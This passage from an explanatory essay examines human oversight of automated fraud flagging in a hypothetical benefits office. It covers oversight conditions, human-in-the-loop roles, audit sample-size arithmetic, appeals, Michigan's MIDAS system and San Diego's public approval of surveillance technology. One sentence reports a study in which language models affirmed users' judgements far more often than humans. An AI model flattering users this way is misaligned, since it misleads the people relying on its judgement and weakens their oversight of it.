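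Both approaches send doubtful cases to people and leave the rest to the software. This saves a lot of time, but it misses high-confidence mistakes. If the software has matched a claimant with the wage record of someone with the same name, the fraud score may be 0.97, and a reviewer who reads only borderline files will not see the case.

Stopping the whole system is the most powerful intervention available while it runs. Staff can do this in a second, but it can take them weeks to realise they should, because a fault that affects one claim in 50 looks like a few isolated errors to anyone who sees only their own cases. Stopping the system also delays correct suspensions and does not help families who have already lost their money.

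Sterz and colleagues list four things that an overseer needs in order to reduce risks:

- causal power, meaning that they can really change the system or its effects
- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation to see what to do
- self-control, meaning that they can decide on an action and carry it out, which a job too dull for anyone to concentrate on can prevent
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to do the job properly

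They argue that someone with the first three is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has the right intentions. A reviewer who sees only a name and a score has some causal power, because clicking "reject" works, but has almost no epistemic access. The manager who sets the cut-off has far more causal power, because it affects all 2,000 flags, but may know even less about whether those flags are right. The main purpose of an audit is to find out whether they are.

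### What is the person there for?

Sterz and colleagues assume that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that lawmakers often require a human without saying what the human is for. The paper identifies nine possible roles, which the table applies to the benefits office.

| Role | What the person would do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch wrong flags, including those that fit the data but not the family's circumstances |
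| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the suspension |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as someone whose case deserves a person's attention |
| Accountability | Take the blame or pay if the suspension is wrong |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that somebody checked, or represent human values |
| Friction | Slow the suspensions down |
| Warm body | Keep a job that a machine might take |
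| Interface | Help claimants to deal with the system |

These roles need different powers. To correct mistakes, a reviewer must be able to change the result. To give reasons, a reviewer needs insight into the system but not the power to overrule it. Someone whose role is to absorb blame only needs to be present. The drone study *Don't blame me* suggests that an overseer's knowledge and influence matter less if the aim is only better performance. For someone whose role is to add friction, causing delay is part of the job. If the office waits three days before it stops a payment, the claimant has a chance to telephone.

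Crootof and colleagues would regulate the whole system of people and machines, because rules about the person alone tend to produce someone to blame. In 2017, the destroyer USS John McCain hit another ship and ten sailors died. Neither helmsman had noticed that the wrong station was steering, because the display that showed this used such small type. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers.

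Crootof and colleagues think American railway regulators do better. Companies that design automatic braking for trains must allow for how little information an operator can take in at once and for the limits of human memory. A similar rule for benefits software might require the screen to show the matched records, or might limit the number of flags a reviewer receives in a day. Crootof and colleagues admit that such detailed and costly regulation may be harder to justify where failures do not kill people.

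In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) gives a relational account of oversight, in which professionals' ability to oversee a system depends on how they deal with one another, with the developers, and with the people whose lives they affect. For example, two reviewers who compare notes may realise that both have seen the wrong-name mistake that week, but the supplier can correct it only if one of them has a contact there. Banks worries that confident AI output will discourage people from asking colleagues for advice, and cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did.

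Nobody has tested whether offices with better relationships catch more errors, and a manager could object that such conversations take time away from reviews. But participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops also wanted to exchange views with other overseers, even after overseeing the system for only 20 minutes.

### An audit of 299 decisions

Suppose that the office wants to know whether fewer than 1% of its flags are wrong. It picks flags at random, and experienced reviewers spend 15 minutes on each. If the true error rate is e, the probability that n random flags contain no mistakes is

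(1 − e)ⁿ

The office wants this probability to be no more than 5% when e is 1%, so that a system that bad would rarely pass by luck:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

If reviewers find no mistakes in 299 randomly chosen flags, the office can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The reviews take 74.75 hours, or about 1.25 days of the office's review capacity. The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of flags, so an office with a million flags could use the same sample size.

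This assumes that the reviewers notice every mistake, which the evidence on human overseers makes hard to believe. If they notice only half, a 1% error rate looks like 0.5%, and the condition becomes

0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This requires 598 flags and about two and a half days. The office can find out how much its reviewers miss by slipping some files with known mistakes into the pile.

Requiring a sample with no mistakes is also a severe test. A system that is wrong only 0.5% of the time meets the standard, but 78% of audits of 299 flags would find at least one mistake. If the office allows one mistake, it needs 473 flags, or about two days, for the same confidence. If it finds 15 mistakes in 299 flags, the error rate is probably between 3% and 8%, and the manager has good reason to stop the system and find out why.

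The office can do this alongside its other work. If it uses 60 of its 240 daily reviews for randomly chosen claims, it finishes an audit of 299 in five days and can start another the next week. Regular audits matter because the software and the claims both change.

A random sample can still miss the fruit pickers whose seasonal wages cause errors in the software. If they account for one flag in 200, a sample of 299 has a 22% chance of including none of them. To be as confident about fruit pickers as about flags overall, the office would have to sample 299 flags from that group, which would take another day and a quarter. The audit also does not measure fraud among claims the software never flagged.

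### One family's suspension

The office flags about 40,000 claims in a month of 20 working days. If it audits 299 of them, a family that wrongly lost its payment has less than a 1% chance of having its file checked. An error rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 400 wrongful suspensions a month. An audit that finds no errors might even hurt the family if an official cites it as a reason to trust the flag.

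The family therefore needs an appeal, which deals with its own case but requires people who have just lost their income to do the work. Many will not appeal. Suppose 100 of a day's flags are wrong and one claimant in 20 appeals, the share Cigna expected among its patients. Even if every appeal succeeds, 95 families get nothing back. Appeals take little of the office's time largely because so few people make them.

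Michigan's unemployment agency relied on claimants to object, with very bad results. As Crootof and colleagues recount, a system called MIDAS flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to electronic mailboxes that they often did not check. If they did not reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved. A later audit found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, and that 44% were wrong even where a person had reviewed the case. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud, which those figures suggest would reduce the errors but still leave many.

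The Michigan audit came after the harm, as critics of audits would expect, but it could have come before. An agency can let a new system flag claims for a few days without acting on them, and audit the flags first. With an error rate of 93%, the chance that three random cases are all correct is about one in 3,000, and checking three cases takes 45 minutes at the benefits office's pace. Payments to dishonest claimants would continue a little longer because of the trial. It would not reveal faults that develop later, so the office would still need regular audits.

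Agencies can also reduce the burden of appeals by continuing payments until the claimant has had a real chance to answer, though they may never recover some of that money. They can correct similar cases without waiting for complaints. If one appeal shows that the software confused two people with the same name, staff can search for every other suspension based on a name match alone, which can help families who did not know they could appeal.

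### Can public approval become a formality?

San Diego has tried something close to the public approval that Green recommends for algorithms, but only for surveillance technology. According to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026), the city passed its surveillance law in 2022 after a controversy over undisclosed streetlight cameras. A Privacy Advisory Board reviews each technology, and the city council must approve it before the police can use it. The City of San Diego requires departments to submit an impact report and a use policy for each technology.

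The law originally gave departments a year to get approval for equipment they already had. StateScoop reports that the requirement covered more than 300 technologies, or nearly six approvals a week. In 2023 the council extended the deadline to September 2026. KPBS (2024) reported that by January 2024 only a handful had cleared the process, and that the police, who were well ahead of other departments, had sent the board about two dozen. The council amended the law again that year to exempt tools such as databases and security cameras.

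The city's review board was short of review capacity, as the benefits office had been. Government Technology reports that the city gave reviewers more time and later reduced what they had to review, and that many officials and residents also supported grouping similar technologies. Grouping seems better than exempting databases, because the board still sees everything, whereas an exempt database gets no public review.

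The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *San Diego Police Department's 2025 Annual Surveillance Report* (2025) recommended that the council accept the police's report only with changes, and complained of limited and inconsistent performance indicators. Without consistent figures, a board has little evidence for judging whether a technology works.

Pandey and Saxena (2026) think the problem is more fundamental than workload. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, they describe a "legibility trap", in which agencies record public participation in forms that are easy to file, such as attendance counts and coded comments. These records can hold suggestions for improving a system, but they tend to lose demands not to use it at all. The agency can still truthfully report that it consulted people.

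Pandey and Saxena examined 22 documents from three places. In Allegheny County, call screeners were good at spotting faulty scores, but the important choices were made before the county consulted the community. Detroit fully documented public participation in its police surveillance programme, but nothing changed. Oakland partly escaped the trap with one of the strongest American laws on police surveillance, though the law's organisers pointed out that its exception for "exigent circumstances" let the city avoid its requirements. Pandey and Saxena chose these places because they differ, so the study cannot show how common the trap is. It also relies on written records, which may not reveal whether officials had good reasons for going ahead.

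To keep review from becoming a formality, Green proposes giving the reviewing body the power to reject a system and making leaders put their reasons for using it in writing. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Blaming investigators is harder for a chief who has already had to argue in public that the system was fit to use and that his officers could catch its mistakes.

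Pandey and Saxena doubt that legal requirements are enough, because officials still have to document whatever participation the law demands. They point to early Scandinavian projects in which workers helped design the technology they would use. Trade unions independent of the employer supported those workers, and one project ended in a legal agreement. A claimants' organisation with its own lawyers might play a similar role in the benefits office.

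The reviewing body could also make its approval temporary, and let it lapse if an independent audit finds too many mistakes or if the agency fails to carry one out. The agency could then no longer keep the system just by completing the paperwork. But this would do little for people who object to the system however accurate it is. They need a hearing before the agency buys the software, when refusing it still costs little.
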